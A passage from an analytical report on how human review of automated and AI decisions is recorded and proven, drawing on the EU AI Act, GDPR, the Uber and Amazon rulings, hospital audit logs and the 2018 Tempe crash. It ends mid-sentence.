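Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

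The six-month minimum is short compared with the time a dispute can take. Cigna's disputed spreadsheets covered January and February 2022, and the lawsuit over its bulk denials began in July 2023. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from those two months when the case started. Keeping logs also helps only if someone can find them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but can't show that these cover their AI systems.

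The duty is also limited to logs that the AI system itself generates. An employer might buy a system that scores job applicants and have its staff accept or reject them in separate personnel software. The AI system's log would contain the scores, and the personnel software's log would contain the time of each decision and the documents the reviewer opened. The employer could keep the first log for six months, delete the second after a week, and arguably still comply with Article 26.

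### What reviewers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns system design, requiring providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

Awareness is a low standard. An employer could explain automation bias in a training session without showing whether reviewers resist it. The article doesn't require a test of how often they accept wrong outputs, although a test with deliberately inserted errors could measure this directly.

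Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. It must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The table sets these conditions beside the records that the Act prescribes:

| Provision | Condition of good oversight | Prescribed record of the reviewer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, most high-risk systems | None directly | None specified |
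| Article 12, remote biometric identification | None directly | Names of those who verified the result |
| Article 14 | Reviewers can understand, interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | None |
| Article 19 | None directly | None beyond keeping the system's logs |
| Article 26 | Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support | None beyond keeping the system's logs |

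Time is missing from both columns. It may be part of "necessary support", and a person with ten seconds per case can hardly oversee a complicated system effectively. A regulator could therefore find that an impossible workload breaches the Act, but it would need evidence of the workload, and the Act doesn't require anyone to record it.

Providers could fill this gap through their instructions. Article 14 lets them specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A provider could state that each case needs five minutes of review and have the software log the time. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff for this work, so a deployer might dispute a limit on caseloads. A provider that advertises faster decisions also has little commercial reason to set such a limit.

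### Standards and guidance

Technical standards could eventually specify the missing fields. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. In 2025 European standards bodies were drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. An international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, dealt with logging by AI systems. The standards committee still had AI Act standards to publish when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report.

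If these standards require review time to be logged, they will need to define it. Otherwise, products could measure it as differently as EHR vendors do, with one logging the minutes a case was open and another the minutes of active use.

The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 14, and the July 2026 law added Article 26 to the list. The Commission's draft guidelines at that time covered which systems count as high-risk and what users must be told about AI, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a *Records guide*, which offers companies practical recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive but isn't legally binding.

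### When a decision is "solely automated"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018, and the AI Act does not change it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker would usually qualify. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the organisation must then usually let them obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

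Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they finalised in 2018, under which human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, when they assess the risks of the processing.

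A job description and training records can show a reviewer's authority and competence, but whether the reviewer considered the relevant data in a particular case depends on what they did at the time. Reviewers at a European company who signed decisions in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna doctors described doing, would probably fail this part of the test however well qualified they were.

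Having a person review the file at the end of the process may not be enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. To show how strongly its staff rely on a score, a lender would need to know how often they depart from it and what else they consider.

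### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this kind of evidence in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, which its software had helped to detect. The drivers argued that the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

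Uber therefore lost on this point because it did not prove what its reviewers had contributed to the decisions about these drivers. Saying that it had reviewers and describing their role was not enough.

An oversight record might have helped either side. Uber would have had a much stronger case with a record showing that a reviewer spent 20 minutes on a driver's trip history and that the same team rejected a third of the software's fraud signals. A record of 100 closures in an hour with no files opened would have supported the drivers. The ruling doesn't oblige companies to log review times, and a court could accept other evidence, such as a reviewer's notes or testimony. But testimony about one routine decision becomes less reliable as months pass, especially if the reviewer has made thousands of similar ones since.

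The case also shows why the burden of proof matters. A company that has to prove real human involvement has a reason to keep good records. But if the person affected has to prove there was none, a company with rushed reviewers may be better off with a log that contains only the word "approved".

### The European Data Protection Supervisor on time and workload

The most detailed official discussion of reviewers' working conditions is *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It covers all automated decisions, including those made by fixed rules without AI. It offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't breach it, but regulators may well draw on its reasoning.

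The paper argues that a process is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises deployers to treat a system as though it were operating alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. This goes further than the usual legal test, because the organisation would have to assume automation from the start and design the review to counter it.

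The EDPS says that organisations should give reviewers enough time for the kind of judgement involved. For example, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. The EDPS sets no minimum, which is sensible given how much the two tasks differ, but this leaves an auditor without a figure to compare with the log. The organisation would have to establish one itself by timing careful reviews of each type of case.

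Two of its examples show how workload and targets can stop staff from using a formal power to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

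A timing log would have shown that these staff were hurried, but not that a manager had told them not to change the algorithm's answer. To discover that, an investigator would need the targets and instructions in force that day, which an oversight record could link to.

The paper recommends regular external audits that check, among other things, whether reviewers have enough time and information, whether they suffer from alert fatigue and how much they depend on the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly treats this as a reason for further questions. A high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, and the same is true of approvals of Claude Code's prompts.

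It also suggests ways to test attention, such as seeded-error tests. For example, airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught them.

The paper warns against scapegoating a reviewer who misses something. Investigators should ask why the system allowed an unmanaged burden of alerts, rather than why the reviewer didn't stop the error. They can explain that burden only if somebody recorded how many alerts there were.

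### Proof or paperwork

People who work on compliance disagree about how much of this to record. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) raised the question on a European Commission forum, using the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can show that the override happened, but perhaps not what the doctor saw, how confident the system claimed to be, which version of the model was running or whether the doctor could still intervene. Another contributor, Royce Priem, adds that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless the software captures them then.

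That is a strong argument for automatic capture, especially of workload. A hospital may be able to work out from its release records which model was running in March, but it can't work out how many cases a doctor had open at 3:02 pm unless something logged them. None of the lists in the discussion, including Phiri's, covers time spent or the number of open cases. (Phiri has their own commercial-style framework for such records, so they aren't neutral about the need for them.) IAPP also rejects an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, their authority, the triggers for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. A company could supply all of this evidence even if its reviewer had only ten seconds per case.

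One objection to keeping more records is the expense and work they add. The European Union justified its July 2026 changes partly on the grounds that compliance had been more burdensome than expected. Extra fields need storage, security and staff who can interpret them, and small companies have fewer people to do this. Filling in the record can also take the place of reviewing the case. Another contributor to the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki, proposes that reviewers record the subject and aim of each decision, the limits of their authority and their reasons. If that took two minutes per case, a reviewer with 60 cases a day would spend two hours on it, and would probably soon be pasting in the same sentences.

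Software collects timestamps and counts of open cases, which spares the reviewer most of that burden. The harder objections are that these records intrude on the reviewer's privacy, an intrusion European law also limits, and that they prove less than their supporters hope. They can show that oversight was lacking more easily than they can show it took place. If a log shows that someone decided 400 complex cases in an hour, no reasonable court would find that they had considered all the relevant data. If it shows four minutes on each case, the reviewer may have spent that time reading or waiting.

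To prove that its oversight works, a company would need the timing data, a record of which documents each reviewer opened, and the share of planted errors reviewers caught. It could collect the first two for every case and the third from a small sample. The AI Act does not require this combination, but a company in Uber's position could have presented it to the court as evidence.

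## Privacy: the French rulings on Amazon's warehouse scanners

Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not prove what its reviewers had done, whereas Amazon's French warehouse company was penalized for keeping too much detail about its workers. On 27 December 2023 France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company, Amazon France Logistique, €32 million, mainly over data from workers' handheld scanners. Two years later the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. It accepted the disputed measurements but agreed with CNIL that Amazon had stored them for too long without a good reason.

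Amazon's software timed warehouse workers much as an oversight record would time people who review AI decisions. The rulings therefore give some idea of how much detail about reviewers an employer in Europe may collect and keep.

### Three indicators from a scanner

Amazon's warehouse workers scan each item when they store, remove or pack it. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary, reports that Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators this way. Supervisors could see the time of each scan, the worker's latest error, the number of items scanned in the last hour and any interruptions. The scanners could fully track "direct tasks", such as storing items, but not "indirect" ones, such as training a new colleague.

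CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the authority's summary of its decision, describes the three indicators that it found unlawful:

| Amazon's name | What triggered it | Closest equivalent for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | A scan less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | A very short decision latency |
| Idle time | No scans for ten minutes or more | A gap longer than the inactivity threshold |
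| Latency under ten minutes | No scans for between one and ten minutes | A short gap, perhaps caused by an interruption |

Amazon used "latency" to mean a pause in work, not the time taken to make a decision. Only the first indicator resembles decision latency, and its threshold is almost the same as the disputed 1.2-second average at Cigna. Amazon treated two scans that close together as a possible error, although putting an item on a shelf takes much less thought than denying a medical claim.

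### Why CNIL objected

CNIL accepted that Amazon had to manage busy warehouses closely and that this could justify using scanners. But it objected to how much the company did with the data.

Amazon relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis in the GDPR that lets an organisation process personal data without consent. The organisation must need the data for a legitimate purpose, and the person's rights and interests must not outweigh that purpose. Employers often use this basis because consent is rarely valid at work, where staff can't easily refuse.

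According to CNIL, the three indicators failed this test. The speed indicator let Amazon monitor every storage action to the nearest second. The other two covered any pause of more than a minute during a direct task, so a worker might have to justify stopping at any time. CNIL also thought Amazon could protect quality and safety with the many other indicators it already had.

In setting the fine, CNIL took into account that the system put several thousand people under continuous pressure and gave Amazon an advantage over its competitors. An organisation that times reviewers to protect patients or claimants would have a more sympathetic purpose, but the same figures can easily be used to monitor reviewers' productivity, as Cigna's monthly spreadsheet on its doctors suggests.

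Amazon defended the indicators in a statement reported by SecurityWeek. It said that the speed indicator helped ensure that workers checked items for damage and used safe postures, and that tracking idle time helped it find supply chain problems quickly. But it promised to stop the speed indicator from signalling handling speeds and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. These changes may mean that Amazon never needed such close monitoring, although the large fine it faced also gave it reason to make them.

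### Why the court accepted all three

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État overturned CNIL's findings on the three indicators (judgment no. 492830). The court held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from an association of the EU's highest administrative courts.

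PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* quotes the judgment in translation and gives the reasons for each indicator:

- **Stow Machine Gun:** It applied to only one of four direct tasks and picked out abnormally short intervals so that Amazon could find and correct storage errors. The court found that it did not dictate how fast anyone worked.
- **Idle time:** It appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan during a direct task. Shorter pauses did not trigger it, however frequent they were, and it did not govern the breaks that workers must have by law.
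- **Latency:** It covered only the periods immediately before and after scheduled breaks, which the court considered too limited to be an excessive intrusion.

The court's account of the third indicator is narrower than CNIL's, which mentions no link to breaks. The difference affects which pauses a worker might have to explain:

| Pause during a direct task | Signal on CNIL's description | Signal on the court's description |
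|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes in the middle of the morning | Yes | No |
| 4 minutes just before a scheduled break | Yes | Yes |
| 12 minutes in the middle of the morning | Yes | Yes |

According to the court, a worker could go to the toilet mid-morning without producing a signal. This probably explains much of the disagreement about the pressure to justify every pause.

The two bodies also seem to have differed over what the intrusion was. To detect scans 1.2 seconds apart, the software has to time every scan. CNIL objected to this constant timing, while the court focused on the few intervals that produced a signal. The court's ruling therefore gives little support to an employer who wants to store the latency of every review, because that record would include the normal intervals too.

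### The problem with 31 days

Amazon lost on data minimisation, the GDPR rule that organisations may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The company kept all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days and used them to reassign and help workers, plan shifts and assess performance.

CNIL had considered these purposes separately. A supervisor who wants to help someone struggling with a task can use live data and doesn't need to know about a pause three weeks earlier. For planning, training and assessment, CNIL thought each worker's totals over a period such as a week would be enough.

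The court agreed that Amazon had breached the rule. The GDPR requires an organisation to prove that it complies, and PPC Land reports that Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days. The court called this serious negligence, given how much data the company had stored.

The ruling doesn't make 31 days a legal maximum, and an employer with the same weak reasons could break the rule with a shorter period. The €15 million fine also covers several breaches that Amazon had not contested, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly about how it used their data.

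### Applying the tests to reviewers

Neither decision concerned people who review AI output. The table applies the decisions' reasoning to them by analogy, and a regulator or court could reach a different conclusion.

| Test | Decision latency | Concurrency | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find decisions too fast to have involved a check | Establish how many cases competed for the reviewer's attention | Explain a gap in an unfinished review |
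| Threshold | Flag only times too short to read the item | Count open cases at each decision, not every second | Flag only long gaps |
| Scope | Decisions that could harm someone | Cases in the review tool, not private windows | Gaps while a case is open, not scheduled breaks |
| Retention | Delete the detail when nobody can still contest the decision | The same | The same, or sooner if the entry gives a personal reason |

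A flag for very short latencies would be the easiest to defend because it closely resembles Amazon's Stow Machine Gun indicator. Like that indicator, it would point to a possible error without pushing people to work faster.

But an oversight record needs more than these flags, because an investigator has to compare a bad decision with the same reviewer's ordinary ones. The employer would have to show that collecting the extra data was necessary. It could argue that people affected by its decisions may be entitled to real human involvement, and that it can't prove this without a record. Amazon's indicators served no comparable duty, so the French court had no reason to consider this argument.

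Concurrency is probably less intrusive than the other two measures. It mostly describes how much work the reviewer has taken on or received, and none of Amazon's disputed indicators measured it.

Records of interruptions are the most sensitive, because people stop work for private reasons such as illness or prayer. Asking reviewers what caused each long gap comes close to what worried CNIL. The employer could reduce the intrusion by offering "prefer not to say" as an answer and hiding individual answers from line managers, though some gaps would then remain unexplained.

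### Keeping AI logs for months

The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, almost six times as long as Amazon kept its indicators. The conflict with the French rulings is limited, because the Act's requirement covers only logs that the AI system generates and, for deployers, data protection law takes precedence where it provides otherwise. A legal duty to keep a log is also a stronger reason for keeping it than a manager's wish to have a month of figures available.

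The Act doesn't clearly require some data, such as a reviewer's pauses. An employer can't justify keeping that data for six months just by storing it in the same file as the AI system's output.

It could instead set separate retention periods for different data. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 cases a month, customers have three months to appeal, and 5% do. The insurer could keep each decision, with its date and the reviewer's identity, for as long as the law requires. After three months it could delete the timing detail for 93% of each month's cases, keeping it only for the 500 that were appealed and 200 others chosen at random.

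An investigator can compare the appeals with the random cases. If reviewers had five or more cases open in 30% of the sample, the true share would probably be between about 24% and 36%, which is precise enough to describe a department. In a team of 20, though, the sample would contain only about ten cases per reviewer, too few to show what was normal for one person. A problem discovered a year later would also be much harder to trace.

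### From patients' privacy to the study of staff

US hospitals have faced a similar question for longer, because researchers and managers there study clinicians through logs kept to protect patients.

Log studies often proceed without each clinician's consent. US research rules let an ethics board waive consent if, among other conditions, a study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Hospitals can also analyse their own logs to improve services without treating the work as research.

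The main ethical objection to reusing access logs to measure work is that clinicians can't avoid being logged. Doctors have to open patients' records to treat them, so they can't opt out of having their evening work measured. Doctors who accept logging as protection against snooping haven't necessarily agreed to let it measure how fast they work.

The measures can also be wrong in ways that hurt particular people. In the Stanford log, senior doctors looked far less active than they did on video, so a manager who saw only the log might judge them unfairly.

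Models that predict burnout from logs raise a further concern because a hospital could run one on the logs of clinicians who had never answered a burnout survey. The hospital would then hold an estimate of their mental state that they had not chosen to give.

There are reasonable arguments for letting researchers study the logs without asking clinicians for consent. A study of existing entries adds no new recording, and researchers can remove names before they start. Asking for consent could also distort the results, because the most overloaded clinicians may be the least likely to answer. Fewer than half of the clinicians in the trial of open records answered its survey, so a log study that could include only clinicians who replied might lose more than half its participants.

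Staff can benefit too, as they did when the same trial helped to end the unpopular one-record rule.

These replies are fairly convincing for studies that publish only group results. They don't justify giving a manager a named doctor's figures, because the harm then falls on that doctor, and the log's existence is no reason to use it against them. The GDPR makes a similar distinction. It generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, as long as there are suitable safeguards, but an employer who wants to use a security log to measure performance has to justify that new purpose separately.

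### What workers can demand

Several laws give workers a say before monitoring starts. French employers must inform and consult the works council before introducing ways to monitor staff. German works councils have a stronger right, since an employer can't introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance without the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation board. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate, when they assess high-risk processing.

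The AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Software that only counts open cases probably wouldn't qualify, but an AI model that scored reviewers from their logs might be a high-risk system in its own right.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps and websites. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It could cover someone who checks AI output for a platform that assigns and monitors the work automatically, but it doesn't cover a reviewer who is an ordinary employee of a hospital or insurer.

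The directive doesn't ban timing such a person's decisions, but it restricts what an automated monitoring system may do:

- It may not process data about the person's emotional or psychological state, which would rule out estimating burnout from a log.
- It may not process data about private conversations, including those with other platform workers. Even the time of a chat message between two reviewers could fall under this ban.
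- It may not collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, so logging has to stop when they sign off.

Platforms must also tell people which of their actions the system monitors. If those people are employees, the platform also may not use monitoring in a way that puts undue pressure on them, and it must consult their representatives about major changes.

Consulting reviewers can improve the record as well as protect them. For instance, they can explain that they look up policies in another program, which the record would otherwise show as inactivity. But reviewers who learn the exact threshold for flagging a fast decision can wait just long enough to avoid it. Employers can't solve this by monitoring in secret, because the GDPR requires them to tell staff what data they collect and why. Seeded-error tests avoid the problem because reviewers have to catch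 deliberately planted errors, and waiting alone doesn't help them do that.

### What each safeguard costs an investigator

An employer can limit the intrusion by restricting who sees the data and in how much detail. Each restriction removes something that an investigator might need:

| Safeguard | How it works | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | A code replaces the reviewer's name, and someone else holds the key | Needs the key to interview the reviewer or match phone records |
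| Team-level totals | Managers see figures only for a group | Can't tell which reviewer was overloaded |
| Sealed detail | Nobody opens the full log without a defined reason, such as a complaint | Can't search it for early signs of trouble |
| Restricted access | Only a few people outside line management can open the log | Has to wait for permission and may depend on their help |

Pseudonyms are the least burdensome option, but they protect people poorly in small teams. If only one reviewer works on Sunday nights, everyone knows whose code appears then. Changing the codes every month would help, but an investigator without the old keys could no longer compare a reviewer's bad decision in June with their good ones in May. Pseudonymized data also remain personal data for an employer who can identify the person, so the GDPR still applies.

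Team totals protect reviewers' privacy better but lose much more information. If five reviewers handle the same number of cases, and four take 150 seconds per case while the fifth takes 10, the team's average is 122 seconds, the same as if all five took 122.

Weekly figures for each person, which CNIL suggested for Amazon's staff assessments, have a similar weakness. A reviewer who normally spends three minutes on each of 300 cases a week might rush through 30 of them in 20 seconds each. The weekly average would fall only from 180 seconds to 164. That may be enough to decide who needs training, but it would not reveal the ten minutes in which those 30 cases received almost no review.

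Sealing the log preserves this detail while keeping it out of daily management. An employer could give managers weekly team totals and store the full log under pseudonyms, with the data protection officer holding one key and the works council another. A complaint or accident would justify opening the log for the relevant hours, along with the random sample for comparison. The employer should agree the reasons for opening the log in advance and include seeded-error tests among them. Otherwise, it won't be able to link working conditions to missed errors until someone has been harmed.

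An audit trail needs to record who opens the sealed log. In the Amazon case, CNIL also found that several people shared one account for the warehouses' video surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had viewed the footage. If managers can open reviewers' logs through a shared account, reviewers can't check whether anyone has read them without permission. A company may also break its promise to keep the logs sealed when a manager wants evidence for a dismissal. Some countries reduce this risk for accident recordings by protecting them in law.

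## Incident investigation: hospital audit logs and the 2018 Uber test-car crash

People are most likely to open a reviewer's sealed log because of an accident or a lawsuit. Hospital audit logs already serve as evidence in malpractice suits, where they often show when a clinician opened a record but seldom what the clinician took in. Investigators had richer data after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They established that the car's operator had not been watching the road and that Uber had rarely checked whether its operators were watching, but prosecutors charged only the operator.

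### How audit trails reach a court

Before electronic records, a dispute over whether a doctor had read a note in the chart depended largely on whom the jury believed, according to *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two*, an article from the US law firm Hinshaw. Now the patient's lawyer can ask for the audit trail, usually during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

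According to the Maine law firm Norman Hanson DeTroy, lawyers in the state have to request the audit trail specifically and explain why it might lead to admissible evidence. A typical reason is a dispute over when a physician viewed an X-ray report. Berman (2019) reports in *Audit Trail ‘Meta Data’ Leaves Tell-Tale Signs in Medical Malpractice Actions* that a New York appeal court applied the state's policy of "liberal discovery" to audit trails in the *Vargas* case.

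Some hospitals have resisted releasing audit trails by citing peer review privilege, which keeps clinicians' reviews of each other's work confidential so that they can speak frankly. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS, a law firm's newsletter, describes a case about a child who died after brain surgery. The child's parent received two charts that seemed to differ, suspected that someone had altered them, and asked for the audit trails. A federal court in Illinois held that the privilege did not cover the audit trails.

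The ruling also matters for internal safety reviews. Staff who investigate an incident can use the log to build a timeline before they interview anyone. The law may protect their discussion and conclusions, but the original log remains available to a court. Even if a hospital tells nurses a review is "only for learning," it can't promise that nobody will later use the same timestamps against them.

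### What a log can settle

*Caution*, an article about printed records that don't match the electronic ones, describes a case in which an audit log cleared a doctor of an apparent cover-up. The printed chart seemed to show that the doctor had added information two days after learning of the lawsuit, but the audit trail showed that the doctor had entered it earlier. The patient's side still resisted, so the defence had to persuade a representative of the EHR vendor to testify about how the software worked. The case ended in dismissal after considerable time and expense.

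Logs can also show how long someone looked at a record. Contemporary OB/GYN describes a surgery department that studied how its residents (trainee doctors) reviewed CT scans before operations. The researchers could tell which residents opened the record, whether they viewed the images or only the written report, how many images they viewed, and for how long. Senior residents viewed more images than junior ones.

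The study describes ordinary practice, which a lawsuit about one patient usually doesn't. Suppose a log shows that a resident viewed 40 of a scan's 300 images in 90 seconds before an operation that went wrong. That is close to normal if experienced residents typically view 50 images in two minutes, though it would look careless without the comparison. The normal amount may still be too little, in which case the whole department has a problem, not just one resident.

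Patients' lawyers use viewing times. In *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible*, the cardiologist and lawyer Sandeep Mangalmurti advises doctors to assume that the software monitors everything they do and to consider how a jury would see it.

### Disputes over completeness and meaning

Both sides may argue that the log is incomplete. Hinshaw warns that EHR software may vary in what it keeps, and compares it with a drawing program that kept only the date of the last change. A printout can also omit parts of a complete log. Relias Media's *How E-discovery Is Changing ED Malpractice Defense* mentions a malpractice case in which a partial printout was misleading.

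A complete log can still be hard to read. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), another law firm, reports that the inspector general of the US health department wanted hospitals to keep audit logs running whenever staff used the EHR, and to store the logs as long as the clinical records. But the firm found that logs were often cumbersome and very hard to decipher, and that the inspector general had offered no practical guidance on using them to spot misconduct.

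People most often argue about what an entry means. A defence lawyer quoted by Relias Media notes that the log records when staff used the software, not how long they spent with the patient. An emergency doctor might spend ten minutes at the bedside and 30 seconds in the chart. Logged times also contain the errors that hospital researchers found when they compared logs with observers' records.

| Question in a lawsuit | What the log can show | What remains open |
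|---|---|---|
| Did someone alter the note after the lawsuit began? | The time and author of each entry | The reason for a late entry |
| Did the doctor see the test result before sending the patient home? | Whether the doctor's account opened it before then | Whether the doctor read it, or heard the result by phone |
| How long did the doctor study the scan? | The time between opening it and the next logged action | Whether the doctor was looking at it throughout |
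| How long was the doctor with the patient? | Nothing directly | Almost everything |

An oversight record would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses in court.

### Reconstructing the operator's trip in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency, so she was a reviewer who had to decide within seconds.

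The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had several sources of data on what she was doing. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Camera facing the operator | She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads |
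| Log of the tablet that operators used to note events | She last used it about 19 minutes before the crash |
| Records from a video-streaming service | Her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm; the crash was at 9:58 |
| The driving system's data | She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact |

No single source showed what Vasquez was doing. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet and that her personal phone had been in her purse. The video alone was consistent with her using the tablet because the phone was out of the camera's view, and the streaming records alone were consistent with a phone playing in a bag. The tablet's log ruled out her explanation for the downward glances, and investigators found a slot below the tablet that could have held a phone.

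The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip, and the operator spent almost 11 of them looking down. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a person to respond instantly when an automated car endangers someone. Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It would clearly have been unreasonable to expect a timely response from an operator who depended on the car's warning. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency with 1.2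 seconds left, held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### The videos Uber rarely watched

Uber had cameras facing its operators long before the crash. Supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the videos, and the company said spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

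Uber recorded a check only if it found a violation, so it couldn't say how many checks had produced the 18 violations. If there were 20 checks, phone use was probably widespread, at least among operators whom colleagues had reported, but if there were 2,000, it was rare.

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Nobody had reported or reprimanded her, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at video of her before the crash.

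In September and October 2017, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. Until then, a second operator had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave this task to the driver, who used the tablet for it, and told the NTSB that having one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. A second operator could have spotted Herzberg or reminded the driver to watch the road.

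The extra task doesn't explain this crash, because Vasquez had not used the tablet in the 19 minutes before it. It seems more important that she no longer had a colleague in the next seat, who would probably have noticed her streaming a show.

The Uber test car's operator had a light workload by the usual measures. She was supervising one car, had been driving for about 45 minutes, and showed no signs of fatigue. An oversight record designed to detect overload would have shown no problem. The NTSB pointed to automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it rarely fails. The university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant also had a tolerable caseload and still found the work dull. A low recorded workload can therefore also be a warning sign, particularly if the reviewer has almost nothing to do between failures.

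Uber's changes after the crash addressed this problem more directly than a caseload limit would have. The company returned to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two hours. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### One report, one prosecution

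The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

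The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations after the Tempe crash to organisations: two to the federal government, two to Arizona, one to an association of motor vehicle authorities and one to Uber. It did so although it later told the US Senate that human error was behind the large majority of road deaths. A rule already required operators to pay attention, so telling them again would have added little.

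The criminal case considered only Vasquez's conduct. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. By September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The plea meant that the offence could later count as a misdemeanour and that no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

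US law partly separates safety investigations from blame. The NTSB doesn't decide who is liable, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. But the rule doesn't protect the underlying records. Tempe police obtained the streaming data themselves, and within days of the crash they released video of Vasquez's face in the moments before it.

### Who the data points to

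The video incriminated Vasquez because it showed what she did on one trip. Videos of other trips could have shown how often operators looked away and how long Uber had tolerated it. The amount of evidence investigators collect therefore partly determines whether it implicates an individual or an employer.

Workload data works the same way for reviewers of AI output. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious error by an AI system while 12 cases are open:

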